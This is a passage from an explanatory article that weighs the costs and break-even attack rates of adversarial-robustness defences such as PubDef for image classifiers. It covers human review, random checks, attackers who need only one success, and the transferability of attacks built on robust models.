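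**Human review** has a similar effect if reviewers catch a larger share of errors under attack than of ordinary errors. If they catch 90% of the errors under attack and no ordinary errors, a ratio of 100 becomes 10. If they catch the same share of both, total costs fall but the break-even rates don't change.

The random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend also give a likely upper limit on $p$. If reviewers check $n$ inputs and find no attacks, the owner can be about 95% confident that $p$ is below $3/n$. About 110 clean checks are therefore enough to show that $p$ is below PubDef's break-even point with equal costs, but about 10,500 are needed when attacks cost 100 times as much. These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every attack they see, and they apply only to the rate under the current defence.

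### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats every attempt as a separate input with its own cost, but many attackers need only one success. Against PubDef, such an attacker would need 2.7 independent attempts on average, so the owner would lose as much as without a defence, only slightly later. The defence then helps only if failed attempts use up the attacker's resources or give the owner time to notice the attack.

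The calculation also uses one average cost for all errors under attack. An attacker who can choose targets will go after the largest payment or the most sensitive file, so the average from past incidents may underestimate the cost of the next one.

All the accuracy figures come from tests on photographs, using attacks that stay within a small perturbation budget, and stronger attacks could lower them. Better transfer attacks cut the accuracy of a similar defence, ensemble adversarial training, to 22%. If PubDef's accuracy under attack also fell to 22%, its break-even point with no defence would rise from 2.8% to 7.6% with equal costs, and adversarial training would be more accurate under attack even if no attacker had the weights.

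Finally, the formula counts only the owner's losses. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 image classifiers and found that attacks built on adversarially trained ones transferred better than those built on ordinary ones. A company that publishes a robust model might therefore give attackers a better surrogate to use against other companies. But Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates helped only against robust targets, so it isn't clear which companies would be worse off.
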